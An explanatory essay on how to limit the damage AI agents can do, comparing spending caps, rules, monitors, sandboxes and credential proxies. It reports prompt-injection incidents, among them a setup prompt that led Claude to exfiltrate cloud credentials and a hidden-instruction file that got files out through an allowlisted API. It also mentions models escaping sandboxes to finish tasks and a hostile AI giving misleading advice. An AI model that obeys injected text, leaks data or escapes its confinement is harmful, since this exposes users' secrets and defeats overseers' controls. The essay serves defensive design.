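# Bounding the Blast Radius versus Constraining Behavior When Delegating to AI Agents

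## Two ways to limit the damage an agent can do

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to do things such as run code, call online services or place orders, with little or no step-by-step direction. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a user states a task in ordinary language and the model calls one tool after another until it has finished. Anyone who delegates work this way has to give the agent access to something of value, such as files, accounts or money, and decide how to limit the harm if the work goes wrong. One way is to limit what the agent can access, and the other is to limit what it may do with that access.

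Suppose a researcher wants 200 recordings transcribed and gives an agent an account with a cloud provider, which rents out computers by the hour. The agent will choose how many machines to rent, what size, and for how long. The researcher could put $50 in the account and leave the rest to the agent, or leave a company credit card attached and tell the agent to launch only small machines.

Suppose a small machine costs 5 cents an hour and the largest costs $30. With the $50 and no rule, the agent might rent the largest machine, use it badly and run out of money in under two hours with nothing transcribed. The loss would be $50. With the rule and the credit card, the agent can't make that mistake, but it can start 1,000 small machines and leave them running for 48 hours over a weekend, which would cost $2,400. Neither limit prevents harm that costs no money. If the account also holds the only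 copy of the recordings, the agent could delete them from a small machine after spending only $1.

### The basic terms

The researcher in this example is the principal, the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts and whose money or systems it uses. The word comes from economics. John Danaher's 2014 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies illustrates it with a buyer who has no time to view houses and hires someone else to look and negotiate. The buyer is the principal, and the house-hunter is the agent, who wants the fee, won't have to live in the house, and can lie about how many houses he saw.

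In computer security, "principal" has a different meaning, which causes some confusion. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a computer system grants authorizations. In the cloud example, that would be the agent's own login. The economists' sense is the useful one for delegation.

To act on the cloud account, the agent needs a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets its holder act on an account or service. Whoever holds the credential can do everything it permits. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it holds, whatever it decides to do. With the credit card attached, the researcher's blast radius is the card's limit plus everything stored in the account, however good the agent's record is.

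One reason to judge even a well-behaved agent this way is prompt injection, in which text placed in an agent's input gets it to follow someone else's instructions. The text might be in a web page or document that the agent opens while working. Telling agents to ignore any instructions they come across would not work, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, because an agent has to read a tool's documentation and act on it to use the tool. They distinguish an attack from a sensible change of plan by where the new instruction came from and how far it alters the task.

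Sometimes the harmful instruction comes from the user. Anthropic's engineering article *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked the employee to run it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told Claude to read the file holding the employee's cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's defenses inside the model depend on the user's intent, and the request didn't seem unusual because the user had typed it. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

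A resource bound, such as the $50 limit, restricts what the agent can reach or use up, including files, networks, credentials or money. A behavior constraint, such as the rule about small machines, restricts which actions the agent may take with the resources it can reach.

### What is limited, and how

Resource bounds and behavior constraints differ in what they limit. Either kind of limit can be enforced or can depend on the agent choosing to follow it, so a cap is not necessarily firmer than a rule.

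A hard limit is one that code outside the model enforces, refusing the action whatever the model says. A soft limit works only if a model respects or recognizes it. This gives four combinations:

| | Hard: code outside the model refuses | Soft: a model has to respect or recognize the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Resource bound** (what the agent can reach or use up) | A prepaid account that holds $50 and rejects further charges | "Spend no more than $50," written in the prompt, with a credit card attached |
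| **Behavior constraint** (what the agent may do with it) | A cloud policy that refuses every request for a large machine | "Launch only small machines," written in the prompt |

The budget in the prompt is the instruction people are most likely to mistake for a cap, because it names an amount. The agent can still charge up to the credit card's full limit. If the model loses count, misreads a price list or follows an injected instruction, spending continues past $50, so the blast radius is the same as if the researcher had left the budget out of the prompt.

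The cloud policy is the reverse case. It restricts choices, as a rule does, but the model can't override it by arguing. When the agent requests a large machine, the provider's software checks the request against the policy and refuses it. So a hard behavior constraint does shrink the blast radius, though perhaps not enough, since the 1,000 small machines would all pass.

Training a rule into a model doesn't guarantee that the model will always follow it. Christodorescu and colleagues call a guarantee of the form "train the model to never do X" conditional and statistical, because it holds with a probability that depends on the input and the context. If a monitor refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% it lets through. They contrast this kind of guarantee with a feature of ordinary processors that marks parts of memory as data that must never be run as a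 program. Programmers can build other defenses on top of that feature because it works every time.

Some limits are harder to categorize. A classifier model screens another model's actions and flags the bad ones. Ordinary code may then block those actions, but it blocks only what the classifier recognizes, so the limit is soft. Human approvals are even harder to categorize, because the agent cannot bypass the code that holds an action until somebody approves it, but that person may well approve a bad action. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "prescript" for something close to this, a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, meant to make room for human judgment about whether the access is needed.

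The line between resource bounds and behavior constraints is also blurry. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can open a folder on the user's computer in one of three modes: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. Leaving a folder out is clearly a resource bound. Forbidding deletion in a folder the agent can otherwise edit is a hard behavior constraint. Read-only access could count as either. The label matters much less than whether code or a model enforces the limit.

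### Where the ideas come from

Hard resource bounds are about as old as shared computers. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a simple one in which the processor stores two numbers for the running program. The base is the lowest memory address the program may use, and the bound is how many addresses beyond it the program may also use. Hardware checks every memory reference against that range. Only a supervisor program can change the two numbers, and an ordinary program cannot make itself a supervisor. This restriction matters as much as the check, because a program that could change its own bound could give itself access to more memory.

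They also give examples of what would now be called hard behavior constraints, such as a file that users may open only on weekdays between 9 and 4, or one that they may change only if two of them agree.

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is best known for its design principles. One is least privilege, under which every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. Its main benefit, they write, is that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error." Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless somebody has given a reason to allow it. Its modern form is the allowlist, which permits only listed destinations, sellers or actions. They offered these principles because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, but it was possible to make the flaws fewer and less serious.

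Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a program. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a developer who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else on the site. If the developer then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different privileges. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its maker can list the permissions in advance. An agent's permissions have to be worked out from each new request, possibly while its memory already contains text from strangers.

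"Blast radius" in this sense comes from cloud engineering. All Things Distributed's *10 Lessons from 10 Years of Amazon Web Services* (2016), an essay by Amazon's chief technology officer Werner Vogels, starts from the premise that everything eventually fails, in many ways that designers can't foresee. Engineers therefore had to learn to manage the blast radius of a failure without knowing what the failure would be. Kang (2025), in a talk for Amazon's cloud business, defines the term as the maximum impact a failure might have. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares that architecture to a ship's watertight walls, which confine the water from a hull breach to one compartment.

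An intended blast radius is only an estimate until something enforces it, though. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter on chaos engineering (causing small failures on purpose to find weaknesses), describes how some experiments meant for a small percentage of users set off cascading failures and reached more of them. The engineers had to make an emergency stop.

The third source is philosophical. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked how the builders of an AI far more intelligent than people could keep it from doing catastrophic harm, and divided the answers into two groups. As Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), summarizes them, capability control limits what the AI can do, so that it poses no threat "whatever its motivations might be," while motivation selection tries to give it benevolent, or at least unthreatening, motivations from the start. *Superintelligence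 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists the main forms of capability control: boxing the AI off from the world, arranging incentives so that it benefits from cooperating, stunting its abilities, and setting tripwires that shut it down if it crosses a boundary.

Bostrom's division between capability control and motivation selection is closer to the one between hard and soft limits than to the one between resources and behavior. A cloud policy that refuses requests for large machines restricts the AI's choices, but it would count as capability control because it holds regardless of what the AI wants. The match with hard and soft limits is also imperfect, because Bostrom counts incentives as capability control even though they work only on an AI that responds to them. Danaher remarks that incentives seem to overlap with motivation selection.

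Some of Bostrom's doubts about capability control also apply to more modest cases. If the builders stunt the AI too much, it is just another piece of dumb software, and if they stunt it too little, it overcomes the handicap. A box needs human gatekeepers, whom a clever AI might trick. *Superintelligence 13* adds that such methods may only delay the danger until somebody less careful builds an unconstrained AI. That last worry has little bearing on the 200 recordings, but the first is relevant, because a researcher who puts only $2 in the account makes the agent very safe but probably useless.

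### Supervising the agent or containing it

Anthropic's article combines these ideas for agents already in use. It divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but the potential damage keeps growing as models become more capable and people give them more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier.

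The damage per failure can easily grow faster than the failure rate falls. If a new model fails a tenth as often as the old one, and its owner is reassured enough to connect it to systems where each failure does a hundred times as much damage, the expected damage rises tenfold.

Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid. To complete a task, Claude models have escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment in which code can reach only listed files and network addresses. Hard limits are therefore only as reliable as the code that enforces them.

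Anthropic sees two broad approaches. The first is to supervise what the agent does by having a person approve its actions. Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of the requests they saw, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each request as the number grew. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. The second approach is to limit what the agent can do, using sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort into this approach, and it says that many of its most surprising security failures happened there too.

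Supervision lowers the chance that a harmful action goes through, but the agent can still do anything that a tired user will approve. Strictly, then, it doesn't cap the blast radius, although Anthropic presents both approaches as ways of doing so. The article is more exact about specific mechanisms. Controls on the agent's environment set a hard boundary on what it can reach, so a credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whoever is at fault. System prompts (standing instructions to the model), classifiers and training shape only what the agent tends to do.

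A principal can also decline to delegate. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview's blast radius too high to ship the model. But it argues that holding back means giving up more and more, now that agents can do work that once took a person or a team. It expects broader release of similarly capable models as defenders harden critical systems and safeguards mature.

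## What a cap guarantees and what a rule guarantees

If a researcher gives an agent a cloud account that holds $50 and rejects further charges, the agent can spend at most $50, whether it is careful, confused or following a thief's instructions. In general, if a cap stops spending at B, the principal loses at most B whatever the agent does, so nobody has to predict its behavior. The cap holds even for behavior nobody has imagined, which lists of forbidden actions tend to miss. The guarantee covers only what the cap counts, in this case money.

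A rule guarantees that certain sequences of actions never happen. Neither this guarantee nor a cap's means much unless the limit is hard, and even a hard cap usually permits more than its stated amount.

### How losses get past a cap

The simple guarantee assumes that the account stops working the moment spending reaches B. If the provider adds up charges only every so often, there will be an enforcement delay, which is the time between the moment spending crosses the limit and the moment something blocks further use. If the agent spends r dollars a minute and the delay lasts d minutes, the most it can spend is

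B + r × d

Suppose the cap is $500 and the agent rents 120 of the largest machines at $30 an hour each, or $60 a minute in total. It reaches the cap after 8 minutes and 20 seconds. If the provider takes ten more minutes to cut it off, the machines cost another $600, which brings the total to $1,100, more than twice the cap.

The delay weakens the guarantee more than this example suggests. The principal chose B, but r depends on what the agent does. If the agent had rented 1,200 machines, the same ten minutes would have cost $6,000, for a total of $6,500. To get a figure that holds for every behavior, the principal has to set r to the highest rate the account permits, which requires a second limit, such as a maximum number of machines running at once.

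Many caps also refill. A daily cap of B limits spending over n days only to n × B. For example, a cap of $500 a day permits $500 every day until someone notices, and it permits $1,000 within a few minutes if half is spent just before midnight and half just after. A prepaid account that automatically tops up from a credit card has no real cap except the card's limit.

If an agent can use k accounts with a cap of B on each, it can spend at most k × B in total. If it can also open new accounts, k is as unpredictable as its spending rate.

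These corrections multiply. With k accounts, n days and a delay on each account every day, the bound becomes

k × n × (B + r × d)

Three accounts with the $500 cap and the ten-minute delay could lose $16,500 if left alone for five days. This assumes each account can spend $60 a minute and the provider lifts the block every midnight without deducting the previous day's overrun. Even this formula fails if the agent can run up debts larger than the balance, for example by trading with borrowed money.

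### What a rule can forbid

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which policies can be enforced by a monitor that can only watch a program run and stop it. The monitor can check each step before it happens, but it has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

Such a monitor has to judge each run on its own. It can't allow a violation on the chance that later steps will correct it, because the run might end first. It can act only on violations that show up after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call the policies that meet these conditions safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and if it does happen, a finite sequence of actions is enough to show it.

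Schneider's first example is a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file. If the program has read one and then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it. The monitor allows every other step.

This policy would have stopped Claude from sending out the employee's credentials in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise. It would also make a coding agent close to useless, because coding agents constantly read files and have to contact other services. The employer wants secret information to stay inside, but Schneider shows that no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly that. A message carries information from a file if the message would have been different had the file been different, and the monitor observes only one run. It can enforce a stricter policy that prevents leaks but also blocks a good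 deal of harmless work, and even a policy that forbids everything would qualify.

A monitor also can't make anything good happen. In another of Schneider's examples, a customer pays a seller for a service. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything other than serving the customer, but the seller can still do nothing. At no point has the seller definitely failed to deliver, because the service might still come. Similarly, a monitor could stop an agent from deleting the 200 recordings but couldn't make it transcribe them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such tools, finds that in current systems, too, blocking unsafe individual actions doesn't ensure that the agent completes the task safely. It adds that runtime monitors for AI agents provide guarantees about only the next step or a short stretch of steps.

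The positive half of Schneider's result also requires that the program cannot tamper with the monitor and that the monitor sees every relevant step. In the file example, "send" has to cover every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target." Likewise, a rule against sending email does not stop an agent from posting the same text in a public comment.

The monitor must also be able to stop whatever causes the violation. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. That is a safety property, since a finite wait is enough to break it, but no monitor can enforce it because no monitor can stop time. Rented machines pose a similar problem because they cost money for every minute they run, even after the agent is halted. A monitor that enforces a cloud budget therefore needs the power to shut down the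 machines as well.

### Why a budget is also a rule

By Schneider's definition, a spending cap is itself a safety property. Any run that breaks a $500 cap contains a first charge that takes the total above $500, and the actions up to that charge are enough to show the violation. A monitor can enforce the cap by storing the running total and refusing any charge that would take it above $500. A provider that counts charges late records each one only after it has happened, too late to refuse it. The tightest limit such a provider can enforce is B + r × d, the cap plus what can be spent during the delay.

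Schneider also classes access control as a safety property, so a list of files an agent may open is logically the same kind of thing as a rule about what it may do with them. The practical difference between resource bounds and behavior constraints is what someone has to know to write them.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's analysis to AI agents, using the example of an assistant that handles email and payments under three policies. The first limits how much the assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. To enforce it, code needs a counter for each recipient and day, and a trusted clock. The second forbids the assistant from sending anything after the user revokes its access, so code only needs to record whether that has happened. The third forbids emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Code can't reliably tell whether an email contains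 personal data, so this policy needs a judge, such as a classifier model, that will sometimes be wrong.

Ray proves that a gate which checks each action before it takes effect can enforce exactly the safety policies its memory can track, provided a judge correctly answers questions like the one about personal data. If the judge makes mistakes, the gate has only some probability of stopping every violation, and that probability falls as attempts accumulate. If the judge independently misses 1% of violations, an agent that attempts 100 of them will get at least one through 63% of the time. Repeated attempts don't weaken a counter that correctly enforces a limit on transfers.

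A stricter judge stops more attacks but can also keep the agent from finishing its tasks. Ray ran an agent through 949 test episodes in which attackers tried to hijack it. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. A strict gate cut that to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A more permissive gate blocked 12% of calls and let 30 attacks succeed, but that improvement could be due to chance. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when the gate was on. Blocking an action changes what the agent does next, so tests of an agent without a gate don't show how it will behave with one.

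Caps are also easier to check for mistakes in advance. Ray shows that software can determine whether a set of caps, quotas and revocation rules could block anything, as long as the totals only go up and the code compares each total with a fixed number. If the rules use two counters that can also go down, and test whether they have reached zero, no general method can check this.

Writing a budget requires knowing what things cost and every way money can be spent, while writing a rule requires knowing which actions do harm. The budget is much easier to write for the transcription job because it covers the weekend of idle machines even if nobody foresees it. Protecting the recordings still requires a separate limit. The researcher can use both, because monitors that run together enforce all of their policies at once.

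### The economics of restricting an agent's choices

So far the cap has been a guarantee about the worst case. Economists have also studied whether a cap is a sensible limit on average when the agent knows more than the principal about what each job needs but doesn't want quite the same outcome. Bengt Holmström introduced this problem in 1977, according to *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011). The principal can't see what the agent sees or pay it according to its choices, so the principal can only name a set of permitted actions and let the agent pick one.

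In a standard example, a job needs somewhere between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and only the agent can see how much. The agent always prefers to spend $20 more than the job needs. Overspending and underspending both harm the principal, and the harm grows with the square of the error, so a $20 error is four times as bad as a $10 error.

An agent with no limit is wrong by $20 every time. If the principal ignores the agent's knowledge and spends $50 on every job, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about $29. The best cap is $80, which gives a typical error of $17.

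The agent reaches that cap whenever a job needs more than $60. Those jobs need between $60 and $100, with an average of $80, so $80 is the best single amount to spend on them. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the same model to AI agents and gives the general formula, in which the best cap is the greatest possible need minus the agent's bias. Once the bias reaches $50, the principal gains nothing from the agent's knowledge and might as well fix the amount at $50.

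The cap also leaves a job that needs $100 with only $80, which the principal accepts to prevent waste on other jobs. In the transcription example, the researcher wanted a cap for a different reason, to avoid a ruinous bill.

A permitted set doesn't have to be an unbroken range. A principal could allow $20 or $80 but nothing in between. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) finds that an unbroken range, or interval, is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. A cap, which permits an interval, still limits the loss from a badly misaligned agent, but some other set of choices might serve the principal better.

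Gaps in the permitted set can help even when the agent's bias is small. In *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), the agent has to put effort into research to find out what the job needs. The best permitted set then has a cap, and it also excludes the choice the agent would make without research, along with nearby choices. A principal might similarly forbid a cloud agent's usual machine size so that it has to measure the job first. This behavior constraint would look odd to anyone who didn't know the reason.

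A budget works best when an agent makes many decisions, as agents usually do. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) shows that when the agent has a constant bias on each decision, the best limit may be a ceiling on the weighted average of all its actions. The agent can then spend more on one job if it spends less on another. With many independent decisions, such a cap gives the principal nearly the same result as an unbiased agent would.

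Suppose the agent has 100 jobs like the one above and a total budget of $5,000, or $50 a job on average. It would like the same extra $20 for every job, so to stay within the budget it cuts every job by the same amount and still gives more to the jobs that need more. The only remaining error comes from the total need being above or below $5,000. That error is typically about $3 a job, compared with $17 under 100 separate caps of $80.

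A single cap on total spending isn't always enough, though. *Delegating Resource Allocation* (Galperti, 2015) studies an agent that divides a fixed budget among categories and may be biased about only some of them. The best policy can include a cap or a minimum even on a category where the principal and the agent agree, because overspending in one category takes money from the others. For example, an agent that rents too many machines might leave too little for storage, so the principal might reserve some money for storage even though the agent has no bias about it.

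### How well the theory fits an AI agent

Some of these assumptions suit AI agents well. An agent that has opened the recordings knows more about the job than the researcher does, and it has no salary for the researcher to cut if it overspends. Bergemann and colleagues note that an AI's preferences can be shorthand for coherent behavior, so an agent that regularly rents machines one size too large would count as biased even if it has no desire for larger machines.

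The assumption that the principal knows the bias is harder to justify. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) calls it unrealistic for AI systems, but the case for a cap doesn't depend on it. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, where the bias is always toward spending more, the principal should set a single cap and tighten it as uncertainty about the bias grows. If the bias is equally likely to be $10 or $30, the best cap is about $78, compared with $80 for a bias of exactly $20. (Their formula requires that no possible bias exceed the cap.) Letting the agent choose among several caps according to its bias doesn't help, because the most biased agent would gain the most from choosing the loosest one. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* also finds that one cap for all agents is best, whatever the distribution of their preferences, provided that large errors hurt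 the principal sufficiently more than small ones.

The form of the bias matters more than its size. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel looks for the limit that works best against the worst agent the principal might face. If the bias is constant but of unknown size, that limit is a budget, such as letting a teacher give any grades that average 3.0. Lenient and harsh teachers would then assign the same grades, because they disagree only about the average. But teachers who prefer to give everyone a B, or to give mostly A's and D's, can also meet that average, so the school has to fix the spread of grades as well. If the school knows only that the teacher wants better students to get higher grades, the best limit is a fixed grading curve, and the teacher decides only the ranking.

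An AI agent could easily act like the teacher who gives everyone a B. If it spends $50 on each of the 100 jobs without looking at them, it stays within the $5,000 budget but makes no use of its knowledge. Its bias may also change from one prompt to the next, or take a form the principal didn't think to model.

All of these models assume that the agent's goals roughly match the principal's, but a hijacked agent that follows a thief's instructions will send the thief as much as it can, whatever the jobs need. This reverses part of the advice about budgets. The flexibility of a pooled budget works well for an agent with a constant bias, but it also means that a thief who gains control during one job can take the whole $5,000 at once. A separate cap of $80 on that job would limit the theft to $80.

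*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) allows for an AI that may want to do harm. In its model, a designer uses an AI's advice to decide which patients should receive a risky treatment. The designer knows the treatment works for 40% of patients, too few to justify treating everyone. The AI receives one more fact about each patient, which splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the people who need treatment, and the AI reports this. At worst, the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. This false report matches the known rate of 40%, so the designer can't detect it and treats the 60% who will not benefit.

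Checking the AI's report against known data therefore isn't enough. The designer can limit wrongful treatment only by limiting the share of patients whose treatment the AI can influence. If 25% of patients need treatment and the additional fact separates 1% of all patients from the other 99%, a hostile AI can cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly. It can't get the larger group treated, because it would have to report that at least half of that group needs treatment, which would contradict the known 25%. The same restriction limits the good that a helpful AI can do.

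But if half of all patients need treatment, a hostile AI can get either group treated, including the 99%. The size of the bound depends on what the designer already knows about the patients, not on any guess about the AI's motives.

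## Sandboxes and narrow credentials

A spending cap can't stop an agent from deleting the 200 recordings or sending them to a stranger, because neither action costs money. A sandbox can, if it blocks the agent from accessing the recordings or sending anything to the stranger's address.

### How a sandbox restricts code

A program has to go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection. That makes the operating system a good place for the kind of monitor Schneider described, one that sees every relevant step and that the program can't tamper with. Claude Code relies on existing tools of this sort: Seatbelt, which is built into Macs, and bubblewrap, which runs on Linux. According to *Sandboxing*, a page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the restrictions also apply to every program that a command starts. This is important because agents do much of their work indirectly.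 For example, a command to install a package may run the package's own script, which may start another program.

Suppose the researcher starts Claude Code in the folder that holds the recordings. By default, sandboxed commands can change files only in that folder, though they can read almost everything else on the computer. All their network traffic must go through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which checks each requested address against an allowlist and asks the user about any address that isn't on it.

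The file limit and the network limit depend on each other. As Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains, a hijacked agent with open network access could read and send out the keys the researcher uses to log in to other machines. With open file access, it could alter the system to escape the sandbox and then use the network freely.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines only shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs. Claude's own tools for reading and editing files run outside it and follow separate permission rules. Connectors (programs that link the agent to other services) and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) also run outside it, with no confinement. For this reason, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* advises against relying on the built-in sandbox alone when nobody is watching. It recommends running all of Claude Code inside a stronger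 boundary, such as a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

The sandbox's defaults also matter. In the version Anthropic documented in May 2026, if the sandbox couldn't start because a package was missing, Claude Code displayed a warning and ran commands without the sandbox. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. If the sandbox blocked a command, Claude could ask to rerun it outside. Settings can turn off both behaviors, but until someone changes them, the limit depends on the user's attention to warnings and requests.

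A confined agent may also be able to plant code that runs outside the sandbox later. If it can write to Claude Code's settings files, it can add a hook that runs unconfined at the next launch. A separate Anthropic tool that confines the whole program blocks the riskiest of these files automatically, but the user has to block others by hand. On Linux, the tool lists the files to block only at launch, so it misses those in any project the agent creates afterwards.

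An agent that works through a web browser acts through clicks and keystrokes, but a rule about clicks would be useless because the same click can post a comment on one page and delete a project on another. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website. A deletion has to produce a message that code can recognize, however the agent clicks.

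### Keeping credentials outside

A sandbox is of limited use if it contains credentials that work from anywhere. An early design of Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running jobs, had this flaw. It ran code written by Claude in the same container (a package that isolates a program and its files from other programs on the machine) as the credentials. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an attacker using an injected instruction only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment. An attacker who obtained the credentials could use them to start new sessions with no restrictions.

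Anthropic moved access tokens to where the sandboxed code can't reach them. It decided that narrowing a token, for example to a single code repository, wasn't enough, because choosing how narrow to make it means guessing what Claude can't do with it, and Claude keeps getting better at finding uses for limited access.

Claude Code's web version lets Claude upload code to GitHub without ever holding the GitHub token. The sandbox contains a temporary credential that only Anthropic's proxy accepts. To upload code, Claude sends a request to the proxy, which checks the credential and confirms that the upload is going to the permitted branch of the project. If both checks pass, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

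Other companies use the same arrangement. Docker's *Credentials* describes sandboxes that hold a dummy value where software expects a key, and a proxy that adds the real key to outgoing requests. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a firewall from the hosting company Vercel that does the same.

This design prevents a hijacked agent from copying the token for someone to use later from another computer. It doesn't prevent misuse during the session. If the proxy forwards requests to delete a repository, the agent can delete one without seeing the token. Narrow permissions are therefore still necessary, and the proxy is a good place to enforce them. The branch check is a hard behavior constraint of this kind.

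The right permissions also change with each request, and text from strangers in the agent's memory could influence any attempt to work them out again. Christodorescu and colleagues note that wiping the memory first would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

### Three designs and what they cost

Anthropic has built a different boundary for each of its three main agent products. The boundaries differ in how much the agent can reach and how much the user has to understand.

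The most restrictive sandbox belongs to claude.ai, the chat website. Claude runs code there in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, so the code can't access the user's computer. This boundary mainly protects Anthropic's own systems, and its customers from one another. The drawback is that Claude can't work directly in the user's folders or keep files from one session to the next.

Containers also take time to start. In Managed Agents, every session originally waited for a container, even if it never ran any code. After Anthropic began starting containers only when Claude needed one, the median wait for a first response fell by about 60% and the 95th-percentile wait by more than 90%.

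Claude Code has to work on the developer's own machine to be useful. At launch, it could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to these approval requests. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox, and permission prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

Prompts fell by 84% because commands that stay inside the boundary no longer need approval. Fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean less harm. In the mode that approves sandboxed commands automatically, Claude could delete all 200 recordings from its working folder without asking, so the researcher should give it copies.

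Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to know whether a command will delete their files. Its first version therefore ran the whole agent in a virtual machine that could access only the folders the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder. The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox can let a command run outside it, and an injected prompt or a careless click may trigger this exception. Nothing in Cowork's original design could grant one.

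Anthropic later gave up part of this design. When the virtual machine failed to start, the agent inside it couldn't help the user fix the problem. Anthropic moved the agent's control program out of the virtual machine, but the code that Claude runs still executes inside it. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal. It also moved locally installed connectors outside, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. Those connectors now run as ordinary installed software, which the virtual machine doesn't limit.

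| Design | What code run by the agent can reach | Main costs | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container (claude.ai) | Files from the current session | Start-up time; no lasting workspace | Nothing |
| Operating-system sandbox (Claude Code) | Changes files in the project folder; reads most others; contacts approved addresses | Little delay, but some tools don't work inside it | Judge requests to go beyond the boundary |
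| Virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | Chosen folders and approved addresses | Starting a second operating system; poor visibility for security staff | Choose which folders to share |

Anthropic's comparison lists the local workspace as Claude Code's blast radius. That is accurate for files the agent can change, but by default the agent can read far more than its workspace. The safety of those other files depends on the network limit.

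### Leaks through permitted routes

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise with the malicious setup prompt, nothing stopped Claude from sending out the employee's credentials, and it did so in 24 of 25 runs. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often such tricks work in general, though a thief would have needed only one success.

Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment could have stopped the theft. A network limit would have blocked the data transfer, whoever requested it, and a file limit would have prevented the agent from accessing the credentials.

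The default sandbox might not have been enough, though. It lets commands read most of the computer, so the employee might have needed to block access to the credentials file specifically. When Claude tried to contact the thief's address, the proxy would have prompted the employee for permission, and someone who has just pasted in a stranger's instructions may well click yes. Companies can remove that choice with a setting that automatically blocks every unlisted address.

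The prompt remained a hazard even after the exercise. Staff posted it on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team then added a distinctive string of text to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

In another case, the network limit worked as designed, but the data still got out. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, described it on January 14 and credited the security company PromptArmor with the discovery. Cowork's allowlist included the address of Anthropic's API, which the product needs to function. PromptArmor put a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on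 the allowlist.

Keeping the user's credentials outside the sandbox didn't stop the attack, because the attacker had supplied a different one. Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, which passes requests to Anthropic's interface only if they carry the session's own token. The company couldn't easily have made this check on its servers, where a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer.

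Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as granting access to every function available at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. If the researcher allows a cloud provider's storage address so that the agent can fetch the recordings, the agent may also be able to upload them to a stranger's storage at the same address. Anthropic gives a similar warning about allowing all of GitHub, where anyone can open an account. A safer entry would also specify the account and the operation, but a proxy can check those only if it can read the traffic. Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so an organization that wants this check has to install one that does.

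Limits on the content of data have a similar gap. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, studied agents that handle trade documents shared between companies under contracts that protect certain fields. When only the prompt stated the contract's requirements, the protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases, as expected, since a prompt can't keep data from the model that reads it. When code applied the requirements to each tool call, the fields reached the model in none of those cases. But the code protected only the fields it named, and values elsewhere got through in all 7 cases tested.

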